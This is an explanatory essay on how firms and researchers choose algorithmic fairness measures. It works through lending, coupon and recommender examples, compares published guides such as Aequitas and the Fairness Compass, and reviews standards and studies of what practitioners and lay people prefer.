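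To reduce the gap, Demir and colleagues compared both sets of answers under the same request. Suppose answers for male patients average 8 points and answers for female patients average 6. If the men's answers average 6.5 when reworded for a woman and scored under her request, the reward model accounts for 1.5 points of the gap and the answers themselves for 0.5. Training on the gap between the answers themselves gave the best results in free-form answers, though the chatbot was still more biased than the starting model. Another method, which pushed the chatbot to use the same words for both groups, did well on multiple-choice tests, but the chatbot often added irrelevant remarks about race or gender to longer answers.

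### Recommendations affect two sides

A recommender system, such as one that suggests songs or products, may give users worse suggestions because of their group, or give suppliers too little exposure to earn a living. One measure rarely covers both kinds of unfairness.

Suppose a music app recommends one song a day to each of 1,000 listeners, of whom 800 prefer pop and 200 prefer folk. Listeners enjoy 90% of the songs by established artists and 70% of those by new ones. The app decides to give new artists 200 of the 1,000 recommendations. If it spreads these evenly across all listeners, each group enjoys 86% of its songs. If it sends them all to the folk listeners, that group enjoys only 70% of its songs, while pop listeners enjoy 90%. New artists get the same exposure either way, so an auditor who checked only artists' exposure would miss the effect on folk listeners.

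Conversely, if the app recommended only established artists, both groups of listeners would enjoy 90% of their songs, but new artists would get no exposure. They would have no chance to build the record of plays that might earn them recommendations later.

### Does context let firms choose the test they pass?

One objection to choosing a measure by context is that a firm can usually find something special about its situation. Each of the lender's three cut-offs for group B satisfies a different measure, so the lender could adopt any of them and claim afterwards that its circumstances called for the measure it satisfies. Amazon could have said that it treated all districts with the same number of members alike. Selbst and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to context, but they describe a similar danger, that people sometimes declare a problem solved by redefining it to fit a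 solution they already have.

One reply is that a firm can commit itself in advance. Before it sees the results, it would publish the outcome it cares about, the people it will compare, the errors that matter most and the largest gap it will accept, with a reason for each. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for much the same purpose. If the hospital programme had published its reason for using costs, a doctor might have asked whether equally sick patients cost the same.

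A firm with good data can often predict which measure it will pass, so committing to a measure early does not prevent it from choosing a convenient one. Publishing the results for the measures it rejected would make such a choice easier to spot. Outsiders also need some power to object. Selbst and colleagues warn that the people subject to these systems often have little say, while those with access to developers can get their own concerns treated as the ones that matter.

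The chatbot studies show why it matters to publish the reasons behind a measure. Wang and colleagues argue that tests based on values must state those values so that people can contest them. Demir and colleagues agree that their labels rest on contestable judgments, but they plan to release only the pairs of requests, without the scoring rules or the way they divided the data. Their reason is that they don't want to claim to know which requests deserve the same answer. But they used those judgments to train and grade their models, and outsiders will find the judgments hard to challenge without the labels.

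## Do guides for choosing a measure give usable answers?

A firm can choose a fairness measure by following a published guide, a set of questions about the firm's situation that lead to a recommended measure. A good guide would save time and make it harder for the firm to pick whichever measure it already passes. The imaginary lender and the coupon shop are useful test cases because their figures are already known.

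### Four guides

In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe a free toolkit for checking algorithms for bias. Before releasing it, they asked data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many measures and no guidance on how to link them to the problem. The team then designed a "fairness tree" with policymakers.

The central question in the Aequitas tree is whether a decision helps people or hurts them. For decisions that help, such as giving housing assistance, the main worry is missing people who need it, so the user compares false negatives. For decisions that hurt, such as inspections that lead to fines, the user compares false positives. Aequitas measures each type of error in two ways. For example, the false negative rate is the share of people needing help who don't get it, while the false omission rate is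 the share of people not getting help who need it. Aequitas can also compare selection rates, but it covers only yes/no decisions, so it doesn't test calibration.

In one of their cases, a US city had 150 places in a programme to prevent reoffending and about 400,000 people to choose from. Because the programme helps people, the team looked at false negatives, but they considered the false negative rate unsuitable with so few places. About 17,600 people (4.4%) would reoffend, so even a perfect list would have missed more than 99% of them. The team instead used the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for black people and 3.5% for white people, and treated the difference as a sign of bias.

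But when a programme selects so few people, a group's false omission rate is almost the same as its base rate, so no list of 150 names could have closed this gap. By following the tree, the team had chosen a measure that their model could barely affect. Based on the published figures, the city would have needed about 2,000 places for black people alone to bring their false omission rate down to 3.5%.

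In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), who work at the insurer AXA, offer a longer decision tree called the Fairness Compass. Its first question is whether a law or policy calls for equal representation, such as a university's diversity target. If so, the tree leads to demographic parity or to equal numbers from each group. If ten women and two men apply for a job, demographic parity might mean interviewing five women and one man, while equal numbers might mean interviewing two of each. If there is no such law or policy, the remaining questions are about base rates, the reliability of the recorded outcomes and the kinds of error that matter. The tree can lead to most of the group measures, including calibration, but not to individual or counterfactual fairness.

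The flowchart by Barr and colleagues uses twelve criteria. Its first question is whether the user wants to assess the data or the model's results, but the flowchart covers only the results. It can lead to individual fairness, demographic parity and many other group measures, including some that compare a model's accuracy across groups. It excludes causal measures and models that generate text or images.

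De-Arteaga and colleagues ask three questions instead of drawing a decision tree: what goods or burdens the decision allocates, which past injustices the algorithm could make worse, and what else the choice of measure will affect. For instance, calibration matters more if a person will read the score as a probability than if the algorithm only flags certain cases. Their list of options is the widest of the four, including individual fairness, counterfactual fairness, and measures based on how much each person benefits, such as making the worst-off person as well off as possible.

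### The loan and the coupon in the Fairness Compass

The table applies the Compass to both cases. The loan answers assume that the lender trusts its records. The coupon answers describe a real shop, which has run an experiment but can't identify its persuadables.

| Question | Loan | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy call for equal representation? | No | No |
| Are the base rates equal, or should we treat them as equal? | No, 60% and 40% repay | No, about 40% and 20% are persuadable |
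| Is there a reliable record of the true outcome? | Yes, borrowers repay or default | No, nobody sees the same customer with and without a coupon |
| Does precision or the true positive rate matter more? | True positive rate, because a loan helps people who can repay it | Not reached |
| Is the output a score or a yes/no decision? | Yes/no | Not reached |
| Which errors matter most? | Refusing people who would repay | Not reached |
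| Result | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |

The lender can use the Compass to justify any of three cut-offs, depending on its answers. Equal opportunity means approving 47 people in group B. If the lender blames the gap in base rates on past discrimination, the second answer changes and the Compass leads to demographic parity, with 58 approvals. If the lender cares more about precision, it leads to predictive parity, with 29.

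The result can even depend on whether the lender predicts repayment or default, with the same applicants and the same score. The Compass suggests focusing on precision when a positive prediction harms people and on the true positive rate when it helps them. A model that predicts repayment helps the people it selects, so the lender should equalize true positive rates. A model that predicts default harms them, so the lender should equalize precision, which here is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. This share is 71% in group A. In group B it is 85% with 47 approvals and 77% with 29, so the lender would have to approve fewer than 29 people in B to match group A.

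The Aequitas tree has a similar problem. Under the tree, the lender should compare false negatives because a loan helps people. But equalizing the false negative rate means 47 approvals in group B, while equalizing the false omission rate means fewer than 29. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that lenders have historically excluded some groups, and worry about creditworthy applicants whom a model wrongly predicts will default. That concern supports equalizing the false negative rate (equal opportunity), so three of the guides can lead to 47 approvals if the lender answers their questions in a particular way.

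### The same cases in the flowchart

The flowchart by Barr and colleagues leads somewhere else. The coupon column assumes that the shop sorts customers into persuadables and everyone else.

| Question | Loan | Coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Are we assessing the data or the results? | Results | Results |
| What kind of model is it? | Classification | Classification |
| Might the data be biased? | Yes | Yes |
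| Is there a requirement for equity? | No | No |
| Is the output a score or a yes/no decision? | Yes/no | Yes/no |
| Is the cut-off fixed? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the base rates equal? | No, so use scores | No, so use scores |
| Does precision or the true positive rate matter more? | True positive rate | True positive rate |
| Do half the people have the outcome? | Yes, 100 of 200 | No, 600 of 2,000 |
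| Result | Equal AUC | Equal area under the precision-recall curve |

The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, is the same wherever the lender puts the cut-off, so the recommendation doesn't help the lender choose between 29, 47 and 58 approvals.

The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes how precise a score is across all cut-offs. For an uninformative score, it roughly equals the base rate, which is 40% in one group and 20% in the other. The flowchart leads the shop to use scores because unequal base rates distort yes/no measures, but they also distort the measure it ends on.

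### Questions without an answer for coupons

A real shop couldn't calculate the measure the flowchart recommends, because it doesn't know which customers are persuadable. None of the twelve criteria covers whether a true outcome exists. If the shop describes its model as predicting a number, the uplift, the flowchart leads to individual fairness instead. The shop would then have to say how similar a sure thing is to a persuadable, which is the point in dispute.

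The Compass does include a question about whether there is a reliable record of the outcome, but the shop might answer yes because it has excellent purchase records. Suppose it sends coupons only to persuadables and treats "bought the product" as the true outcome. In each group, 700 people buy, including 400 with coupons in A and 200 in B. The true positive rates are 57% and 29%, so the campaign fails equal opportunity. With "persuadable" as the outcome, both rates are 100% and the campaign passes. People assessing the hospital programme that predicted costs could have made the same mistake, since its cost records were accurate.

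The question about help and harm also leads to the wrong measure in marketing. If the coupon is an advertisement for a very expensive loan, a user who follows the Aequitas tree will compare false positives, because the advertisement hurts people. But a false positive here is someone who sees the advertisement and doesn't borrow, so it does them little harm. It harms the true positives, whom it persuades to take the loan. If the lender reaches only people it can persuade, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, although the advertisement does twice as much harm in group A.

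De-Arteaga and colleagues first ask what the decision allocates, which is the most useful question for marketing. But their guide doesn't help a shop decide whether it is allocating the product or the discount. Their guide and Ruf and Detyniecki's both use job advertisements as an example and focus on whether suitable people see them. Coupons don't have suitable candidates in the way that jobs do, so the guides work best where marketing resembles hiring.

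### Do the guides agree on criminal justice?

The guides disagree more about predicting reoffending than about lending. This is surprising because predicting reoffending is the field's most famous example, so one would expect any agreed standard to appear there.

| Guide | Recommendation for a tool that informs detention |
|---|---|
| Aequitas tree | Compare false positives, because detention hurts people |
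| Fairness Compass | Demographic parity if arrests are too unreliable a record; otherwise a measure based on precision |
| Flowchart by Barr and colleagues | Equal AUC |
| Questions by De-Arteaga and colleagues | Compare false positive rates, but consider calibration if a judge will interpret the score |

Equal AUC comes from the flowchart's worked example, where Barr and colleagues emphasize the true positive rate because mistakes about reoffending are harmful to society. But the people who evaluate tools that predict reoffending don't consider equal AUCs sufficient. The other guides largely restate the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. De-Arteaga and colleagues give reasons for both sides but no rule for choosing when they conflict.

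### A guide for one kind of loan

A guide can be more definite if it covers only one type of decision. Genovesi, Mönig and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures*, propose minimum requirements for banks that use machine learning to approve small personal loans, mainly with Germany in mind. Two of the researchers work at DIN, the German standards institute. A bank would have to:

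1. regularly check its decisions using conditional demographic parity, comparing applicants with similar income and employment status;
2. exclude information that isn't directly relevant to repayment, such as postcode, nationality, sex and marital status;
3. tell applicants which data it uses and what would have to change for it to approve them, for example a higher income.

Genovesi and colleagues point out that banks and applicants would choose different measures, because a bank worries most about lending to people who default, while an applicant who could repay worries about being turned away. Genovesi and colleagues also reject equal approval rates for everyone, because loans harm people who can't repay them. The conditional version of this measure avoids that objection and doesn't rely on repayment records, which may be biased.

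The result depends on what the bank holds constant, as it did when the imaginary lender compared only loans of the same size. Genovesi and colleagues cite the gender pay gap as one way women are disadvantaged in getting credit, yet comparing people with equal incomes removes that disadvantage from the result. They consider income a legitimate factor because it affects whether people can repay. That is reasonable, but a bank that reported only the comparison at equal incomes would hide the effect of the pay gap.

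The requirements also conflict. A bank can't compare women with men unless it knows applicants' sex, which it shouldn't process under the second requirement. It would need to keep that information for testing but leave it out of the model. The requirements don't specify how large a remaining gap is acceptable.

Even so, a bank can use this guide straight away, because Genovesi and colleagues have already made the main value judgements. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on a single domain, linking fairness criteria for recidivism tools to judicial scrutiny.

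To turn the loan requirements into a standard, someone would have to submit its scope, an outline and a justification to a standards committee, preferably with a draft. Experts from any participating country could work on an international standard, but each country would have one vote, so the result would depend partly on which values most countries could accept.

### What current technical standards prescribe

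Existing standards are much more general. The most relevant is ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias in AI from the two main international standards organizations. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment" of people, groups or objects. By that definition, a lending model is biased even when it does what it should, which is to separate likely repayers from likely defaulters. The report and a related standard, ISO/IEC 22989, define fairness in terms that a lender can't turn into a calculation. They describe it as treatment, behaviour or an outcome that respects "established facts, beliefs and norms" and doesn't result from favouritism or unjust discrimination.

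Barr and colleagues praise TR 24027 as practical guidance on managing bias, especially when used with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organizations manage AI. But they note that it can't include everything and often refers readers to recent research. A developer who follows those references faces the same long list of measures again, which is partly why Barr and colleagues drew their flowchart. The European Commission has asked European standards bodies to write more specific standards to support the AI Act.

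According to Genovesi and colleagues, guidance on bias in AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends considering historical and human biases, involving the people concerned and keeping humans in the process. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports that guidelines from the engineering association IEEE rule out software that discriminates against someone because of a trait such as race. These documents describe a process or a goal, but users still have to choose the formula for measuring fairness.

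### Value judgements in the branches

Ruf and Detyniecki write that the Compass makes choosing a measure "a simple, straightforward procedure". Following the arrows is simple, but some of the questions are as hard as choosing a measure without the guide. To answer the question about base rates, the lender must assume either that the records are accurate or that the groups are really equal, the two assumptions Friedler and colleagues described. There is no branch for groups that differ by less than they do in the records. A lender could answer quickly without noticing that it had taken a position on past discrimination.

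Other branches contain legal claims that may be wrong. In another worked example, Barr and colleagues follow the flowchart for software that screens job applications. They say that most jurisdictions require equity in such systems, and conclude that the employer should use demographic parity. They cite the US four-fifths guidelines, among other rules, but under those guidelines a low ratio between two groups' selection rates only obliges an employer to justify its practice. They also describe the rule as limiting the difference between the rates to 20%, when it concerns their ratio. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a more serious error in their formula for the same rule. As printed, it allows selection rates to differ by up to 80 percentage points, so an employer could select 90% of men and 10% of women.

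The answer to a technical question can also settle a moral one by accident. In the flowchart, the lender's measure changes if half of applicants no longer repay. The repayment rate may affect which statistic is informative, but it doesn't affect which applicants have a fair complaint.

One remedy is to discuss goals before using a guide. Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* tells users to work out which groups a system might harm, and how, before they use a fairness tree. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, 2020) describes a programme that offered social services to people likely to face further criminal cases. The team aimed to improve outcomes in under-served communities and reduce existing disparities, and chose a measure that fitted those goals.

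Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues go further in *AI-fairness* and reject a predetermined path. They first tried to get experts from different fields to agree on one method, but this took too long and involved too much literature. Their system, FairBridge, instead uses a questionnaire that experts in law, sociology, statistics and computer science keep revising. FairBridge can offer information and suggest answers, but the people responsible for the AI system make the decisions. This should make the judgements more visible, though the experts who write the questions still influence what users consider.

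### Can a firm game the guides?

The lender's three routes through the Compass show how easily a firm could pick a measure it passes and work backwards to justify it. The large number of measures makes this easier. Majumder and colleagues tested 26 measures for classification models on seven datasets, including credit and bank marketing data, and found that the measures often gave markedly different results on whether a model was fair.

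They also found that the 26 measures fall into seven clusters, and that measures in the same cluster tend to give similar results. They suggest deciding which kinds of fairness matter and testing one measure from each relevant cluster. This would make it harder to present good results on five similar measures as five separate successes. But measures that agree on seven datasets may disagree on others, and Barr and colleagues warn that two closely correlated measures can both be wrong for the situation.

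Even a firm that can't choose its measure may be able to influence whether its model passes. Aequitas lets the user choose a reference group and, under the common "80% rule", treats the ratio of another group's rate to the reference group's as fair if it is between 0.8 and 1.25. Suppose the false positive rates in three groups are 10%, 12% and 14%. Compared with the middle group, the others have ratios of 0.83 and 1.17, so the model passes. Compared with the lowest group, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.4, so it fails. A guide that specifies only "equal false positive rates" leaves the choice of reference group to the firm.

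### Reasons that others can challenge

Ruf and Detyniecki's best defence of the Compass is that it leaves a record of how a measure was chosen. Users of the online version can highlight their path, give a reason for each decision, and show both to the people the system affects. Ruf and Detyniecki stress that the tool isn't meant to impose one solution, and that other people could reach a different result in the same case. If the lender wrote that its base rates reflect real differences in ability to repay, a consumer group would know which claim to challenge and what evidence to look for, which is much more useful than being told only that the model passed a fairness test.

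The record is less useful if the firm wrote it after seeing the results, or if it shows only the path the firm took. Cheng's *What is the Fairness Tree?* describes a partial solution, an interactive version of the fairness tree from Carnegie Mellon University. Users who can't answer a question try one branch, go back and try the other, and then rank the measures they reach. The lender could likewise publish the measures from both branches, along with the number of people in group B who would get loans under each.

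There is little evidence about how well these guides work. The Aequitas team's early trials showed that people wanted guidance, but its paper doesn't report whether the tree helped them choose. The toolkit's website had served more than 2,400 sessions by the time of the paper, which shows interest. Ruf and Detyniecki call their insurance example a thought experiment, and Barr and colleagues work through their three examples themselves. The Carnegie Mellon version is for developers, policymakers and community members affected by the tools. It is still a pilot, and users are asked to explain any question they couldn't answer.

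## What do practitioners and affected people choose?

The evidence is better on how people choose a fairness measure without a guide. Researchers mostly reuse measures from earlier papers, while teams in industry often improvise. People without technical training often choose measures that neither researchers nor industry teams favour.

### Researchers copy earlier researchers

In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler reviewed 312 peer-reviewed articles published between 2015 and March 2025 that assessed algorithms' predictions on real data. The articles used 144 different measures, with a median of three per article. Measures calculated from the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, such as equalized odds, made up about 80% of uses. The table shows how researchers justified their choice of measures.

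| Justification for the measure | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Others had used it before | 75.3% |
| A plausible argument, without evidence | 10.3% |
| Evidence that it suited the case | 4.8% |
| The article repeated an earlier study | 3.5% |

Only 14 articles (4.5%) cited a law or policy to justify their overall approach to fairness. Two involved people who use the algorithm in their work, and none involved people it is applied to.

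Researchers can have a good reason to copy a measure. Almost half of the articles proposed a new method or measure, and researchers who want to show that a method beats older ones need to test them all in the same way. But a bank can't conclude from such an article that the measure is right for loans. The review also covers only published research, and companies may choose differently.

### Teams in industry improvise

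In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems for companies. They found that more companies now use toolkits and guidelines, but that these are still poorly adapted to particular products and industries.

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports interviews with 26 practitioners who had worked on projects in 23 countries. Some of them at first confused fairness with accuracy. Their projects handled fairness inconsistently and often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of it.

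A performance measure can favour one answer to the fairness question without anyone noticing. Suppose the imaginary lender chose its cut-off for group B by accuracy, the share of applicants it classifies correctly. It would classify 79 of the 100 applicants in B correctly with 29 approvals, 77 with 47 approvals and 72 with 58 approvals. So it would choose the strictest cut-off and turn away 40% of B's creditworthy applicants.

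In 2022, Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 people who built recommender systems at seven technology companies, each with over a billion customers a year (*Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, 2025). All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. They usually started with measures from their own earlier projects, which one of them called "intuition-based", and a typical project ended with more than five new measures. Half had trouble reusing their company's older measures because nobody had recorded what they were for.

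All seven companies had specialist fairness teams, but these teams typically got involved only after a model had gone live for testing. Most interviewees could decide whether to act on the teams' advice. One said they would normally remove a single input if asked, but anything requiring a lot of work would need a broader discussion.

In *Measuring the Immeasurable*, Smith and collaborators (2025) used 24 papers on fairness in recommender systems to build a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. They went through it with 15 practitioners at Spotify, the music streaming company, who each started with a possible harm from a system they knew. The first question was whether to measure fairness to the people who supply content, such as musicians, or to the people who receive recommendations. Several practitioners found this difficult because the harm affected both.

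Four practitioners said that choosing between individual and group fairness was one of the easiest steps, but all four picked the option that suited their problem less well. One chose individual fairness to find out whether recommendations reinforced stereotypes about musicians' countries, although that question calls for a comparison between countries. Another practitioner chose a measure of usefulness to users, calling it the "easiest path", because it resembled the company's business goals and would be easier to get a manager to approve.

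### Law, data, convenience and toolkits

The law strongly influences what companies do, but mostly which data they use. The people Yan and colleagues interviewed said their legal teams told them clearly which inputs to avoid, and why. They found fairness advice much vaguer, and several wished it were as clear. Even when the law set a goal, such as not discriminating against job candidates by race, they lacked a standard way to measure whether they had met it.

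Missing data rules out many measures. Smith also interviewed 21 experts on fairness and recommender systems, 11 of them in industry. Some couldn't compare groups directly because they had no demographic data. Smith and Beattie (2022) point out in *RecSys Fairness Metrics* that recommender systems also rarely have a record of the right answer. A team can see that a listener played a song, but not whether the listener would have liked another song better. This makes equalized odds and equal opportunity hard to apply, for much the same reason that a shop can't identify its persuadables.

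Convenience also affects which measures teams choose. Smith's experts said that executives support measures that they can understand and that don't conflict with revenue. One expert in industry said that asking users about unreleased products was too great a public relations risk. Another said there was no time to test a model on thousands of people in every country two weeks before launch. Smith uses the term "pragmatic fairness" for settling for an evaluation that is good enough given a team's constraints. Such an evaluation is often better than none, but a measure chosen to fit a constraint such as a launch date isn't necessarily fair to users.

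The effect of toolkits' defaults is harder to judge. The popular toolkits mostly offer the measures that experts already use, which probably reinforces the copying that Putman and colleagues found. But the recommender teams wrote many of their own measures because existing ones didn't fit. Only two of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review included a controlled experiment, so most of this evidence is people's own accounts of why they chose a measure, and someone who accepted a default may not mention it.

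### What 26 people chose for a credit score

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave these decisions to 30 people in Glasgow with no training in AI. The participants were of ten nationalities and mostly in their twenties, and the researchers spent nearly two hours with each. Participants looked at a model that rated applicants in the German Credit Dataset as good or bad risks. They chose which of the 20 traits in the data to check for unfairness, picked a measure for each trait from a list of eight or invented one, and set the largest gap they would accept.

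The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. Luo and colleagues left out the other four because those participants cared about whether the model used the right information to judge who could afford a loan, not about how its results differed between groups. This makes sense for a study of outcome measures, but it means that more than one in ten participants rejected the kind of question they were asked.

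The 26 participants chose six traits each on average. Gender and being a foreign worker were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, which no discrimination law protects. In total, the participants chose a fairness measure for a trait 128 times.

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness, in a simplified form | 31 |
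| A measure of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get the same decision) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Predictive parity or equal false positive rates | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

US lenders usually start by comparing approval rates, and Northpointe defended COMPAS with predictive parity. These participants never chose approval rates alone as their measure, and hardly ever chose predictive parity alone. Twenty of the 26 also used different measures for different traits, whereas experts tend to use the same measure for every trait.

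The most popular measure changes only the trait itself and keeps the rest of the application the same, so it is weaker than full counterfactual fairness. Any model that doesn't use the trait as an input passes this test, however large the gap between groups. If the lender used the same score and cut-off for everyone, it could approve 58 people in group A and 29 in group B and still pass.

Many participants seem to have wanted this test, since they often said a trait was irrelevant to repaying a loan and shouldn't affect the decision. That demand is reasonable, but meeting it would not protect group B from a model that uses other inputs closely linked to group membership.

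Many of the participants' own measures combined two from the list, such as equal opportunity and the simplified counterfactual test, which can conflict. If one cut-off for everyone led to 58 approvals in A and 29 in B, the true positive rates would be 80% and 60%. Lowering the cut-off for B would close that gap, but two applicants who differed only in their group could then get different decisions. The lender would need a better model to pass both tests.

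Participants also set strict limits. They allowed an average gap of 6% for the counterfactual test on age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign and other workers. Luo and colleagues contrast this with the 20% that the four-fifths rule allows, but that rule concerns a ratio of approval rates, so the figures are not directly comparable. The task also didn't require participants to give up loans or accuracy in return for smaller gaps, so their stated preferences may be a poor guide to what they would accept if a smaller gap meant fewer loans.

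### Dividing money between two borrowers

In an earlier study, *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked online participants in the US to judge outcomes instead of formulas. In the scenario, two people had each applied for a $50,000 business loan from a lender with only $50,000 to lend. Participants rated the fairness of three options: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, or dividing it in proportion to the two rates. With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives the first applicant about $31,800 and the second about $18,200.

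The first experiment had 200 participants, each of whom saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. They rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for every pair. They also preferred it to giving one person everything when the rates were 55% and 50% or 70% and 40%, but there was no significant difference when the rates were further apart.

The second experiment, with 1,800 new participants, added the borrowers' race. The proportional split remained the most popular option overall. When the repayment rates were far apart, participants thought it fairer to give all the money to the borrower with the higher rate than to split it equally, but only if that borrower was black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

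The paper calls the proportional split "calibrated fairness", but this is not the same as calibration within groups. Participants did not compare approval or error rates between groups. The experiments show that people think a better repayment record deserves more money and that race can change their judgement, but not which of the lender's three cut-offs people would prefer.

### Do preferences depend on the question or the person?

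Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people a short series of questions to work out which measure best matched each person's judgements. Demographic parity, which nobody chose in Glasgow, was the best match overall, both for predicting criminal risk and for a medical prediction. This remained true when the researchers explained the alternatives.

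So preferences did not change much between those two domains, or with that explanation. Luo and colleagues' results could differ because their study was about credit, but the methods differed too. In one study the researchers inferred a measure from people's reactions, and in the other people read about eight measures and the strengths and weaknesses of each. The wording of these descriptions may have mattered, especially as nine participants in Glasgow said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand. A better test would give the same people the same task in several domains and vary the explanation at random.

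The number of options may also affect whether people switch between measures. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study on predicting child maltreatment in which participants mostly chose the same measure for every protected attribute. Those participants had only three group measures to choose from, so they had less opportunity to switch.

There is less evidence on whether people favour measures that help their own group. Luo and colleagues didn't tell participants how the model would rate them personally, because earlier research had found that people think a system is fairer when it decides in their favour. Saxena and colleagues varied the borrowers' race but did not report results by the participants' own race. In their second experiment, 74% of participants were white and 9% were black, so an option could get a high average rating even if the group with most at stake considered it unfair.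 For example, if black participants had rated an option 2 out of 9 on average and everyone else 7, the overall average would still have been about 6.6.

### Can a majority decide what is fair?

Luo and colleagues argue that the people a system affects should help decide, on an equal footing with experts, which traits to check, which measures to use and how large a gap to accept. The case is strongest where neither law nor custom settles the choice, as in much of marketing, because the choice is then a value judgement that a data scientist has no special authority to make. Putman and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that experts choose on better grounds, since most of the articles they reviewed simply cited earlier use of a measure.

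One objection is that people can't see the unfairness that group measures are meant to detect. An applicant in group B knows that the lender refused her, but not that it approved 58% of A and 47% of B. One of the experts Smith interviewed made a similar point about recommender systems, and another said that users who feel fairly treated are satisfied, which is not the same as being treated fairly. People may also answer strategically. A third expert suggested that a supplier that knew it had received its fair share of exposure might still complain in the hope of getting more.

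The more serious objection is that a majority can vote for a measure that harms a minority. If group A had nine times as many members as group B, it could outvote B and choose the cut-off that suited its own members. Discrimination law exists partly to prevent this, so a bank could hardly defend an unlawful practice by showing that most of its customers approved.

Self-interest can also distort a vote when no minority is at risk. In the coupon example, the 600 persuadables and 800 sure things would all use a coupon, so 1,400 of the 2,000 customers have a reason to vote for giving everyone a coupon. The vote would show only that people like discounts, and following it would cut the shop's revenue from 12,800 to 11,200.

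Saxena and colleagues give public attitudes a smaller role, as one input to a discussion between technologists and ethicists. They note that people's moral judgements are often inconsistent. For example, people approve of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but don't want to buy them.

Surveys are probably more useful for finding out how much a decision hurts people than for choosing a formula. For example, a lender that followed Buijsman's approach would need to know how much a default harms borrowers in group B, the worst-off group. Those borrowers know more about this than the lender does, and they could answer without knowing what equalized odds means. Answers from group A would not outweigh theirs.

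### A vote on food donations

People can say what they want from a fairness measure without anyone acting on it. Smith held focus groups in which 13 content creators and dating app users designed their own fairness measures, but did not go on to put them into practice.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe developing a decision rule with a nonprofit that matches donated food with organizations that need it. Volunteers deliver the food, so sending it to the nearest organization saves them time, but the organizations in greatest need may be further away. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and the nonprofit's staff each helped build models of their own priorities. For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings in a vote.

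Suppose three models each rank three possible recipients, with two points for first place and one for second. A volunteer's model ranks a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a distant church third. A recipient organization's model reverses that order, and a staff member's model ranks the shelter first, the pantry second and the church third. The shelter gets four points, the pantry three and the church two, so the food goes to the shelter.

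The participants thus decided how to balance need against distance without having to agree on a fairness formula. Lee and colleagues report that the process made the distribution of food fairer and revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had made decisions. But somebody still had to decide who could take part and how much each group's vote should count. The participants also shared the aim of getting food to people who needed it, whereas the interests of a lender and its applicants are more opposed. A lender that let applicants vote on its cut-off would have to decide how much its own vote should count.
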